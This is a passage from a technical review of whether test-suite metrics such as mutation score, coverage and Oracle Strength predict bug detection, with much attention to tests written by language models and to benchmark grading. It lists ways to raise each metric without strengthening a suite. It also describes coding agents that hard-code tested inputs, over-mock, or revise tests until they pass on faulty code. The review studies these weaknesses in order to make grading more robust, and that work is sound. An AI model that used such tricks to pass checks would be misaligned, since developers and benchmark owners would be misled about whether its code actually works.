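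A deeper problem is that the count has no denominator. It shows which edge cases a file contains, but not which ones the program needed. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of Java tests, adds a denominator by listing the values that a test should try for each parameter of the function under test: null for an object, zero and a negative number for a numeric parameter, both values for a boolean, and values around any constant that the code compares with the parameter. A test gets credit for a value only if it passes that value to that parameter, so the call `f(-1, 0)` covers a negative first argument and a zero second argument, but not the reverse.

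By this measure, tests written by four language models covered over 93% of the boolean values but only 38.8% of the empty inputs, 34.8% of the nulls and 23.8% of the negative numbers. Agents may still try more edge cases than people do. True coverage could be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments. Coverage also depends on the prompt. When GPT-5.4 had to write a test plan first, its coverage of nulls rose from 33% to 66%.

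### What assertions add to coverage

Neither profile has a demonstrated link to how much wrong code a suite accepts. The evidence that assertions matter in general is stronger. In *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2015), Zhang and Mesbah assembled 6,700 smaller suites from five Java projects' 5,892 tests, which contained 24,701 assertions. They measured each suite's mutation score, treating any mutant that the project's full suite missed as equivalent.

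One experiment kept every test and varied only the number of assertions. That number's correlation with the mutation score was 0.93 to 0.98. Some positive correlation was almost guaranteed, since adding assertions to a suite cannot make it kill fewer mutants. Without any assertions, the tests still killed between 27% and 72% of the mutants that the full suites killed, because those mutants crashed. The rest ran to the end but returned something wrong, so only an assertion could catch them. A patch written to pass a suite will normally run to the end too, so catching it will normally take an assertion as well.

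The number of assertions in a test is a poor measure of how useful each one is. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) describes a test of internet addresses in the Apache Commons Validator library that contains 472 assertions, of which only 28 contribute to the mutation score. The other 444 may still reject wrong programs that don't resemble any of the mutants.

Zhang and Mesbah also compared types of assertion, using JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts. They built suites of 100 random assertions, all of one type. Suites with `assertTrue` or `assertFalse` killed the most mutants. The paper's text and statistical table agree on this, but the text ranks null checks last and the table ranks equality checks last. The differences between types were only one to three percentage points of mutation score. Still, the result counts against sorting assertions by name. An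 `assertTrue` can contain a comparison of two whole objects, which is why Jhanglani and colleagues examine the expression inside the assertion.

*Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) proposed a measure that depends on what an assertion examines rather than on its name. Checked coverage is the share of a program's statements that run during the tests and influence a value that an oracle checks. A tool records a run of the test and works backwards from each assertion, marking every statement that affected the checked value. Suppose a function calculates a price and also updates the stock level, and the test asserts only the price. Checked coverage excludes the statements that update the stock, which ordinary coverage would include, and so shows that a patch could break them unnoticed.

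In Zhang and Mesbah's data, the tests of the Apache Commons Lang library execute 92% of its statements but check only 59%. When they compared suites with equal checked coverage, ordinary coverage correlated at only 0.01 to 0.63 with the share of mutants that assertions killed. In experiments on seven open-source projects, also reported in *Checked coverage* (2013), Schuler and Zeller found checked coverage even more sensitive to poor oracles than mutation testing. This is partly because a suite without assertions has a checked coverage of zero but can still kill mutants that crash.

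Checked coverage has two drawbacks. The tracing takes a lot of computation, as *State Field Coverage* (2025) points out. Checked coverage also records which values a test checks, but not how strictly it checks them. The assertions "the price is not null" and "the price is exactly 6" get the same checked coverage because they depend on the same statements.

### Oracle Strength

Shi and colleagues measure strictness directly by running the tests. Their measure, Oracle Strength, changes a function's result but not its logic. It reverses a boolean, adds one to a whole number, adds text to a string, and empties a list or adds an element if the list is already empty. It replaces an object with one built from default values if possible, and otherwise usually with null. If the function throws an exception, the measure substitutes another type of exception.

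The test then runs on the altered function. It gets credit if an assertion fails, but not if the altered result merely causes a crash somewhere else. For a substituted exception, it also gets credit if it handles the original type and lets the new one escape. Results that the test never reaches don't count either way:

Oracle Strength = altered results that the test detects / altered results that the test reaches.

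Altering the function's result exposes the weakness in the assertion "x is greater than 5". If the right answer is 8, the altered function returns 9, the assertion still passes, and the test gets no credit. But only one change is made to each result, so credit doesn't prove that the check is exact. If the right answer is 6, "x is less than 7" detects the change to 7 and gets full credit, even though it would also accept any number below 6.

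The experiment used 895 Java functions, all among the most complex 5% of a large sample by at least one of two measures. Four models (GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B) wrote tests for each function under four prompting strategies, which gave 14,320 sets of tests. Shi and colleagues dropped empty placeholders and sets that failed to compile or run properly, leaving 10,329. This filtering removed 65% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's tests, so the remaining ones may be unusually good or may cover easier functions.

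The tests that ran checked most simple results well. Oracle Strength averaged 0.842 for returned values, with 0.899 for booleans, 0.862 for strings, 0.781 for numbers and 0.710 for collections. It averaged 0.625 for exceptions, partly because a test that expects any exception passes whichever type is thrown.

The gap was largest for objects. When the function returned null instead of an object, the tests detected the change in 1,339 of 1,620 cases (83%). When it returned an object of the right type with its contents reset to default values, they detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases (33%). The second group is small, but the difference is large. A patch that returns a plausible object with the wrong contents would often pass such tests.

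Oracle Strength covers only the inputs that a test already uses. With exact assertions, the shipping tests for orders of 80 and 10 would get a perfect score, although they miss both mutants that shift the threshold. The metric also treats the existing function as correct, as mutation testing does. A test that requires one type of exception scores better than a test that accepts several, but if the task never specified the type, the stricter test rejects correct solutions.

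Static profiles also can't detect wrong expected results. In 623 of the 14,320 sets of tests in the experiment, the model had written a wrong expected result, so an assertion failed on the original function. An analyser that only reads the file would class `assertEquals` with a wrong number as strong, but in a grading suite that assertion would reject correct code.

### Mocks in agent-written tests

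An exact assertion can still check the wrong thing. Tests often replace part of the system, such as a database or payment service, with a mock that returns replies set by the test's author. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but the real component never runs, so the test can't detect errors in it. If a grading suite mocks the component that a patch is supposed to fix, a wrong patch passes no matter how strong the assertions are.

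Agents seem to use mocks somewhat more than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), Hora and Robbes examined over 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents added a mock in 36% of the commits where they changed tests, compared with 26% of other commits that changed tests.

Differences between projects account for some of this gap. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors in the same project, the effect was small in the 179 projects where agents were most active, with median rates of 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 projects with less agent activity, it was negligible. They identified mocks by names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and counted a commit if it added at least one such name. The figures therefore measure how often agents add mocks, but not how much of a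 suite depends on them. The study didn't measure whether the tests were worse.

Mocks can also make a test stricter, because a test can check how the program used them. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that should try again if the bank's service times out. In the test, the mock bank times out once and then approves the payment. A faulty version of the function sends a third request after the approval. The correct and faulty versions both report success, so an assertion on the result misses the fault, but an assertion that the function contacted the bank exactly twice catches it.

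Agents are not very good at writing such checks. Ning and colleagues took 165 test suites from Java and Python projects, removed everything to do with mocks, and asked models and agents to restore it. On the Python suites, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro alone reproduced 72% of the reference assertions about calls, while three agents built on it reproduced 37% to 47%. The agent whose Python tests passed most often, at 96%, reproduced the fewest. The scoring required a match with the reference, so some of the missing assertions may have had good substitutes. But the agents were no better than the models alone at detecting faults in how a program uses its dependencies. The agents could run their tests and revise them until they passed, which doesn't require the tests to check much.

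Checks on calls can also reject correct patches. For example, a patch that gets the same data from the database in one request instead of two would fail a test that requires two.

### Raising the scores without strengthening the suite

All of these measures can rise without the suite becoming harder to game, though some take more effort to inflate than others.

| Measure | A change that raises it |
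|---|---|
| Share of strong assertions | Delete the weak assertions |
| Edge-case variety | Add `print(None, 0, "", [])` to a test |
| Edge cases per parameter | Call the function with null and ignore the result |
| Number of assertions | Repeat an assertion |
| Checked coverage | Assert that a result is not null |
| Oracle Strength | Delete tests that reach poorly checked results |

Deleting weak assertions raises the share of strong ones, but the suite still accepts all the code it accepted before, and perhaps more. Rewording a weak assertion can also raise the share. `assertTrue(x)` is weak, but `assertTrue(bool(x))` counts as strong because it contains a function call, even though both accept the same values. With mocks, a test can set a mock currency service to return 5 and then assert that the service returned 5. This assertion counts as strong but passes whatever the submitted code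 does.

The line with `print` earns the maximum for four kinds of edge case without giving the program any input. The measure Shi and colleagues use is harder to game, because the value has to reach the right parameter of the right function. But it still gives credit to a test that ignores the result of the call, and such a test catches only programs that crash.

Oracle Strength is the hardest of these to inflate by rewording, because an assertion has to fail when the answer changes. However, its denominator excludes results that no test reaches, so a suite can improve its score by dropping the difficult cases. Shi and colleagues report the number of results behind each score, which makes dropped cases easier to spot.

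A low score is more informative than a high one. A suite whose only assertion is "not null" will accept almost any wrong answer, but the leap-year suite has only exact assertions and still accepts a wrong patch.

Even tests improved in good faith may do little against an author who can read them and hard-code the answers. Hiding the tests helps less with standard edge cases than with other inputs, because null, zero and the empty list are easy to guess. A program can handle all of these correctly and still fail on ordinary inputs.

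## Correlation studies on real bugs

Researchers have repeatedly compared mutation scores and coverage with the real bugs that test suites detect, so these metrics have a much longer record than assertion and edge-case profiles. The results seem to contradict each other, mainly because researchers disagree about how to treat the number of tests in a suite.

### The standard design

Most of these studies follow a procedure that Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, describe in their review of earlier work:

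1. Collect faulty versions of a program. The faults can be past bugs, errors that someone planted by hand, or mutants.
2. Build many test suites, usually by drawing tests at random from a large pool.
3. Compute the metric, such as coverage, for each suite.
4. Work out what share of the faulty versions each suite detects, and correlate that share with the metric.

These studies often report Pearson's *r* or Kendall's τ. Pearson's *r* is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Kendall's τ uses only the order of the suites. It is the share of pairs of suites that the metric and the detection rate rank the same way, minus the share they rank oppositely. By a common convention, coefficients below 0.4 are weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.7 strong.

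Suite size complicates the fourth step. Adding a test to a suite can't lower its coverage, the number of mutants it kills or the number of bugs it detects. If half the suites in a study have 10 tests and the other half have 500, the large suites will nearly all have higher scores and detect more bugs. The correlation will then be strong even if the score adds no information beyond the number of tests. In that case size is a confounder, a third variable that affects both the score and the number of bugs detected.

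Studies usually control for size by comparing only suites of the same size. Any correlation that remains must come from which tests the suites contain. But this control can also hide a real benefit of mutation testing, which improves suites partly by showing programmers where a test is missing. Adding that test makes the suite larger, so a comparison at equal size leaves out the improvement.

### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

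In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues began by searching the histories of five open-source Java programs and isolating 357 bugs that developers had fixed. For each bug, they had the code before and after the fix and at least one test that exposed the bug. The collection became Defects4J, a benchmark that many later studies use.

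They then compared 480 pairs of test suites. One suite in each pair missed a real bug, and the other was the same suite after a developer had added or strengthened a single test to expose it. If mutants resemble real bugs, the better suite should also kill more mutants, and it did in 362 pairs (75%). Statement coverage rose in only 222 pairs (46%). In the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score rose in 153 (59%).

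The rise in mutation score was often tiny. When coverage stayed the same, the new test killed two more mutants on average. The study used about 230,000 mutants for the 357 bugs, or roughly 640 per bug, so two more kills would typically raise the score by about 0.3 percentage points. A test that closes a real gap in the suite can therefore leave the score almost unchanged.

For 73% of the bugs, a test that exposed the bug also killed at least one mutant that the earlier suite had missed. Just and colleagues call such a bug coupled to the mutant. They examined the other 95 bugs by hand:

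- 25 needed a stronger version of an existing mutation operator, such as one that can delete a `return` statement.
- 7 needed a new operator.
- 63 had no suitable operator. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it.

Seven of the 63 bugs came from extra code and were fixed by deleting it. In the example Just and colleagues give, the deleted code was a branch for a special case. Their mutation operators changed or removed code in the fixed program but never added a branch, so they couldn't recreate this kind of bug. People rarely make this kind of mistake, but the leap-year patch that makes an exception for 1900 also adds a branch for a special case.

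Just and colleagues measured the correlation between mutation score and bug detection using 35,141 suites from three automatic test generators. They looked at the 194 bugs that some of these suites detected and others missed. The correlation was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation between statement coverage and detection.

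They also compared suites with coverage held constant, by counting only mutants in code that both suites executed. For 182 of the 194 bugs, the suites that detected the bug had significantly higher mutation scores. A randomly chosen suite that detects a bug has a higher score than a randomly chosen suite that misses it 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the program, compared with 50% by chance.

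The share of coupled bugs depends on how strictly one defines coupling. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* covers 144 real bugs and 32,002 mutants, and rates each match by how many tests fail and why. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real bug, and about half of the bugs had at least one such mutant.

### The dispute over suite size

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied how well a test suite's coverage predicts its effectiveness. They measured effectiveness by the mutants a suite killed, so their results don't show how well coverage predicts the detection of real bugs. They drew 31,000 random suites from the test collections of five large Java programs, 1,000 at each size, with sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and more tests.

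Across suites of all sizes, coverage correlated with the share of all mutants killed, with a τ of 0.79 to 0.95. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, but the drop varied widely. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. The covered-only mutation score, which ignores mutants in code that the suite never executes, generally correlated only weakly with coverage at equal size. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage.

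Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, applied the same approach to mutation scores and real bugs. For each of 231 bugs from Defects4J, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew thousands of random suites. Mutation score correlated moderately to strongly with bug detection when they ignored suite size, but only weakly or negligibly when they held it fixed. Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more bugs than random suites of the same size. They concluded that mutants are a good guide for improving tests even though the correlation is weak.

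Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that the method itself produces many of these weak coefficients. Their co-authors include Just and Holmes, whose 2014 papers were part of the dispute.

The argument starts from the fact that a suite either detects a given bug or misses it. A yes-or-no outcome can't have a correlation of 1 with a score that varies continuously. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share *p* of the suites detects the bug, the highest possible correlation is

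*r*max = φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where φ is the standard normal density and *z* is the point with a share *p* of the distribution above it. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the bug, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

Fixing the size often pushes *p* towards 0 or 1. Suppose the pool has *N* tests, *K* of them expose the bug, and each suite contains *n* tests drawn at random. Then

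*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool expose it. A random suite with 10% of the tests detects the bug 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to 0.56. With 20% of the tests, the formulas give a detection rate above 99% and a maximum of about 0.22. Even a perfect relationship would then count as weak. At 11 of the 20 sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most bugs had a detection rate below 10% or above 90%.

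Chen and colleagues also object to random suites of a fixed size, because programmers write tests to check a feature or expose a bug, not to reach a certain number of tests. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, since a programmer can add an assertion to an existing test instead of writing a new one. Because size and mutation score rise together, holding size constant necessarily weakens the score's correlation with bug detection. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how much the score improves a prediction that already uses size.

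The ceiling on the correlation weakens the case that mutation scores are uninformative for suites of equal size, but it doesn't show that the true relationship is strong. It also doesn't affect two of the earlier results. Papadakis and colleagues compared the detection rates of their top-ranked suites directly, so that finding doesn't depend on a correlation coefficient. Inozemtseva and Holmes correlated coverage with a mutation score, which isn't a yes-or-no outcome, so the ceiling can't explain the sharp drop in correlation for Joda Time.

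### Past bugs at Google

Petrović and colleagues, in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, asked whether mutation testing would have given a warning before a bug entered the code. They collected 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed and generated mutants for every line the fixes affected. They counted a bug as coupled if at least one mutant of the buggy code survived the existing tests but was killed by the test that came with the fix.

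By this definition, 1,043 of the bugs (about 70%) were coupled. The existing tests already executed the code where the bugs arose, so line coverage would not have flagged that code. The 70% figure, which comes from industrial code in four languages, is close to the 73% from the five Java programs. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Just and Gordon Fraser worked on both.

The 70% is best read as an upper limit on the share of bugs that this set of mutants could have prevented. A developer who saw the surviving mutant would still have had to write a test for it that also caught the bug. Google's system also normally shows only one mutant per line, although most coupled bugs had several.

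Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. Stronger or additional operators could have helped with 27. For the other 23 they found no obvious operator, because the errors lay in places such as configuration settings or a higher-level specification. They concluded that mutation testing helps check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) similarly warns that standard operators may underrepresent algorithmic and data-structure errors in numerical code.

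### Tests written by language models

All of these studies used tests written by people or by older generators. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with tests from 11 language models released by 2025. They tested two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 13 settings.

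They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a buggy and a fixed version. In each setting, the model wrote two suites per method, one from the fixed version and one from the buggy version, with some surrounding code as context. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests in total. The main results use the suites written from the fixed code. A suite detected the bug if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

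Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlations across the pooled suites from all the models, within each model separately, and across the 13 settings, where each setting was a single point with its average score and the share of bugs it detected. The table gives Pearson's *r* across the 13 settings, for complete suites and for random selections of 3, 5 or 10 tests from each suite.

| Metric | Complete suites | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
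|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.702 | 0.695 | 0.833 |
| Covered-only mutation score | 0.493 | 0.354 | 0.386 | 0.532 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.205 | 0.528 | 0.589 |

The raw mutation score, which divides by all of a method's mutants, predicts well which models detect more bugs. Kendall's τ for complete suites is 0.761, so about 88% of pairs of settings fall in the same order by mutation score as by detection rate.

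In these results, though, branch coverage is just as good as the raw mutation score for comparing models, and it takes much less computation. The covered-only score isolates how well the tests check the code they run, but none of its Pearson coefficients in the table is statistically significant. So the strong result for the raw score may come largely from differences in how much code the models' tests reach.

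Across the 13 settings, suite size did not correlate significantly with either the raw mutation score (0.185) or bug detection (about 0.4). Zhao and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier work to how the suites were created. A suite of 300 tests drawn from a shared pool covers more than a suite of 30 because it contains more tests, whereas a model that writes 15 tests for one method and 5 for another may do so because the first method has more to test. Size can still matter for any one suite, because deleting some of its tests can't make it detect more.

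For every model, mutation score correlated weakly with bug detection among the suites that model wrote. Zhao and colleagues calculated each correlation by repeatedly drawing 100 of the methods at random and averaging the suites' results. Averaging over random draws leaves the expected correlation the same as it would be across individual methods, so when one model writes all the suites, those with higher mutation scores are only slightly more likely to detect the bug in their own method.

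Benchmark owners make a similar comparison when they look for the tasks with the weakest tests. Each task has a different program, with its own mutants and likely errors. A test suite with a mutation score of 60% may leave important behaviour unchecked in one task and only trivial details in another. The within-model result suggests that ranking tasks by mutation score would be unreliable, even though ranking models by their average score works fairly well.

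### What 13 data points can support

The coefficient of 0.863 is based on 13 data points. If they were independent, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.96. They aren't fully independent, because two models appear twice and the 11 models come from only six companies. The data support a positive relationship between a model's mutation score and its bug detection, but there are too few points to show how strong it is or whether mutation score is a better or worse predictor than branch coverage.

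These results also don't show what happens when somebody deliberately raises a model's mutation score. A more capable model probably writes tests that reach more code, kill more mutants and detect more bugs, so general ability could explain the whole correlation. Training or prompting a model to kill mutants might improve its bug detection or only its score. Zhao and colleagues leave this question to future work.

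Even a precise correlation would not show what mutation score is high enough. Leith (2026) points out in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* that mutation scores have no validated absolute scale. Leith took about 1,000 individual tests from three Python projects, two written mainly by people and one entirely by Claude. Undoing the code change that came with each test made 95% to 98% of the tests fail, as they should. But when Leith put mutants into code from the same set of changes, the tests killed only 45% to 53% of them.

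The first figure is high partly because programmers write such tests to fit the change. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests are an extreme case because they detect the original bug by construction. Leith's results suggest that tests like these can still miss many other errors in the code they check.

### When the code is already wrong

The correlations across models depended on showing the models correct code. When Zhao and colleagues gave them the buggy versions instead, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection at all three levels.

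One of their examples shows why. The method `StringUtils.equals` should return true if two pieces of text have the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version uses Java's built-in string comparison, which returns false if the other object isn't also a string. So it wrongly returns false when comparing "abc" stored as a string with "abc" stored in a `StringBuilder`, a type for editable text.

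A model that saw the fixed code wrote a test asserting equality. When the same model saw the buggy code, it wrote a test that called the method with the same input but asserted inequality. Because their inputs match, the two tests have identical coverage on any given version of the code. The first test exposes the bug, while the second passes on the buggy code and would fail on the fixed code. Higher coverage doesn't help if the model takes its expected results from the code it is supposed to check.

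Mutation analysis can't be applied to a buggy program when the test suite exposes the bug. Every test must pass on the starting program, because otherwise a failure on a mutant doesn't show that the test detected the change. A test that exposes the existing bug fails on the starting program, so the tester has to remove it first, and the score then describes a suite without its most useful test.

A benchmark with a correct reference patch avoids this problem because its designers can generate the mutants from that patch. The problem recurs when a coding agent writes tests for its own unverified solution, because tests that confirm a wrong solution's mistakes can still have excellent coverage and a high mutation score.

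### From natural bugs to a search for passing code

These studies use bugs that programmers made by accident, and the correlations measure how well a metric predicts detection of those bugs on average. Someone trying to game a test suite needs to find only one weakness in it. If the same simple special case gets past two suites, they are equally easy to game, even if one detects 95% of natural bugs and the other 90%.

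Wrong code from honest attempts can also pass a test suite, and this becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows. If each wrong attempt independently has a chance *a* of passing, the chance that at least one of *k* passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. With 100 wrong attempts, this is 63% for a suite that accepts 1% of wrong code and 99% for a suite that accepts 5%. With 1,000, it is over 99.9% for both, although the first suite still accepts fewer wrong programs on average.

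The coupling results are more informative about selection than the correlations are, because the bugs had already passed the developers' own tests and so were false acceptances. Suppose a benchmark's owners add tests for every surviving mutant, and these tests catch every coupled bug. If AI-written bugs are coupled as often as the human ones that Just and colleagues studied, which is uncertain, the added tests would remove 73% of the false acceptances.

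In the earlier example of a hard task, 71% of the passing code was wrong. Removing 73% of the false acceptances would cut that share to 40%, but raising the mutation score with the same operators wouldn't remove the rest, because their bugs aren't coupled to any mutant.

An author who knows the tests produces different bugs from those that occur naturally. An agent that special-cases the tested inputs always produces bugs caused by extra code, such as a needless special case. Only 7 of the 357 human bugs that Just and colleagues collected were of this kind, so they have almost no influence on any correlation coefficient computed from that data. Even a perfect correlation across all 357 would be of little use for estimating how often such an agent's patches pass.

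## Experiments on faulty code written by AI

Researchers who correlated test metrics with real bugs, including Just and Papadakis, used bugs that people had made. Hamidi and colleagues used bugs made by language models instead. They found that a test suite can reach the highest coverage or mutation score available to it and still miss most of the harder bugs. Part of that result comes from how they chose the bugs and wrote the tests.

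### Collecting the faults

The experiment used two small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini), Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks came from four Python benchmarks, each of which supplies a description, a reference solution and tests for every task. HumanEval+ and MBPP contain short exercises, BigCodeBench tasks need outside libraries, and NaturalCodeBench imitates requests from real users. Hamidi and colleagues collected the faults in four steps:

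1. Each model wrote ten programs from the original description of each task and ten from a version that was deliberately ambiguous or incomplete. This produced 233,300 programs.
2. A language model wrote extra tests to look for differences between each program and the reference solution. A program counted as faulty if its output differed on any test, and 73,785 programs did.
3. They dropped the easy faults, which more than a quarter of the tests exposed. This left 30,513.
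4. For each model and task, they kept only the fault that the fewest tests exposed. The final set has 6,066 faults, about two thirds of them from BigCodeBench.

A model then wrote a new pool of tests for each faulty program, averaging about ten tests each. To build a suite, Hamidi and colleagues drew tests from the pool at random and kept a test only if it raised the suite's statement coverage. They stopped when its coverage matched that of the whole pool. They did this 100 times per fault, and repeated the procedure for branch coverage and for mutation score.

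Every suite therefore has the best score its pool allows. The experiment compares three ways of choosing tests, but it doesn't compare suites with high and low scores. Hamidi and colleagues call the metrics "weak predictors" of fault detection, but they never correlated the scores with detection.

### Triggering and detecting a fault

A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the reference solution's on the test's input. It detects the fault if an assertion also fails because of the wrong output. For example, suppose a version of the earlier shipping program wrongly charges 5 for an order of exactly 50. Any test that places a non-member's order for 50 triggers the fault. If the test asserts that the charge is 0, it fails and so detects the fault. But if the test's author copied the expected charge from the faulty program, the test asserts 5 and passes.

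The table shows the share of faults the suites triggered on each benchmark, averaged over the five models, and the overall averages for triggering and detection.

| Tests chosen for | HumanEval+ | MBPP | BigCodeBench | NaturalCodeBench | All triggered | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 15.4% | 34.1% | 40.2% | 42.1% | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 18.4% | 50.0% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 38.9% | 2.0% |
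| Mutation score | 16.7% | 27.2% | 46.7% | 38.6% | 32.2% | 1.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, mutation testing is marginally better than coverage at both triggering and detecting faults, but branch coverage ranks first on both in these averages. The averages give equal weight to each of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although one has 14 faults and another has 912. Weighting by the number of faults gives trigger rates of about 44% for branch coverage, 40% for mutation score and 37% for statement coverage.

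Branch coverage leads only because of MBPP. Without that benchmark, mutation score comes first in the weighted figures, by 43% to 41%. The 50.0% for branch coverage on MBPP is either wrong or a measure of something else. A suite can't trigger more faults than the pool it came from, and another table in the paper, apparently for the complete pools, gives a trigger rate of 37.6% on that benchmark.

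The ranking is therefore unsettled, and the differences are small outside MBPP. Hamidi and colleagues also found that the three criteria did little better than random selection of the same number of tests. With only about ten tests to choose from, no criterion could have done much better.

### How the choice of faults affects the rates

The trigger rates aren't estimates of how many AI mistakes a test suite misses, because Hamidi and colleagues discarded 59% of the faulty programs as too easy, and the rest should have low trigger rates. If 5% of tests trigger a fault, ten tests drawn at random all miss it 60% of the time. The hard faults are still the relevant ones for a developer who keeps whichever AI attempts pass the tests, since keeping only those attempts also removes the easy faults.

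Some of the faults may not be mistakes. A program counts as faulty if it behaves differently from the reference solution, which can happen even when it follows a vague description sensibly. Half of the programs came from descriptions that somebody had deliberately made worse, and even the original descriptions leave gaps. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, point to an MBPP task that asks for three dictionaries to be merged but doesn't specify which value to keep when they share a key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a hard fault in 912 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, which is a lot even for difficult tasks, and different readings of the task could explain some of these faults.

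A few mislabelled faults can distort a result badly. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether language models can tell correct from buggy hardware designs by reading the code. Its first version had 120 pairs of designs, but in six of them the "buggy" design worked correctly and had failed its tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models seemed to miss.

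### Assertions that copy the fault

The suites triggered about a third of the faults but detected hardly any, so most of the loss comes from the assertions. Hamidi and colleagues had the tests written from the faulty programs, and models can copy wrong results from the code they see, as in Zhao and colleagues' `StringUtils.equals` example. In an example from the 2024 paper *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, a model rejected a correct assertion, saying that the method "is expected to return -2", which was what the buggy code did.

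To measure the effect of better assertions, Hamidi and colleagues removed the assertions from the tests that triggered a fault. They then gave a model the test inputs and the task description, but not the code, and asked it to write new assertions. For suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points, to roughly 8%. GPT-5-mini gained about 16 points on average across the benchmarks, while the other four models gained about 4. The largest gain was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, from 1% to 28.6%. For GPT-4.1-mini on NaturalCodeBench, detection fell from 2.7% to zero.

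For suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, the detection rates in the table are exactly the same before and after the change. Hamidi and colleagues explain that the new assertions leave the inputs unchanged. That explains why coverage stays the same, but not why detection does, because a correct assertion should catch a triggered fault no matter how the test was selected. The experiment is evidence that writing assertions from the description helps, but not good evidence that the benefit depends on choosing tests by mutation score.

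In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) isolated the effect of seeing the code. They used the same five models and three of the four benchmarks, with a milder filter that kept faults exposed by up to half of the reference tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

Tests that a model wrote from the task description in a new conversation detected 25% of the faults. The detection rate was about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer, as happens when an agent writes code and then tests it.

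When the models saw both the description and the faulty code, detection was 13.2 points lower than with the description alone and only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone. The models apparently relied on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests didn't raise detection to the level reached with the description alone. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its own tests, it wrote almost twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

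Line coverage was above 90% in nearly every setting and didn't track fault detection. Suites written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that better assertions explain the difference, although they did not check the assertions directly. On MBPP, even tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions beat tests written from the original description and the code by 11 to 14 points.

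A test that copies a fault also fails on correct code once somebody fixes the program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often this happens in real projects. The experimenters put standard mutants into 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept the mutants that the project's own tests missed but some other test could kill. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code.

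Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. Part of the imbalance arises because the model was asked to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, a procedure many test-writing tools also use. In a grading suite, a test that passes only on the faulty code would wrongly accept the faulty program and reject the correct one.

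Benchmark designers can avoid copying the fault by taking the expected results from the reference patch, so that their tests detect every fault they trigger. The trigger rate of roughly a third is therefore more relevant to a benchmark's grading suite, while the detection rate of 1% to 2% is more relevant to an agent that checks its own work.

### Do standard mutants resemble AI mistakes?

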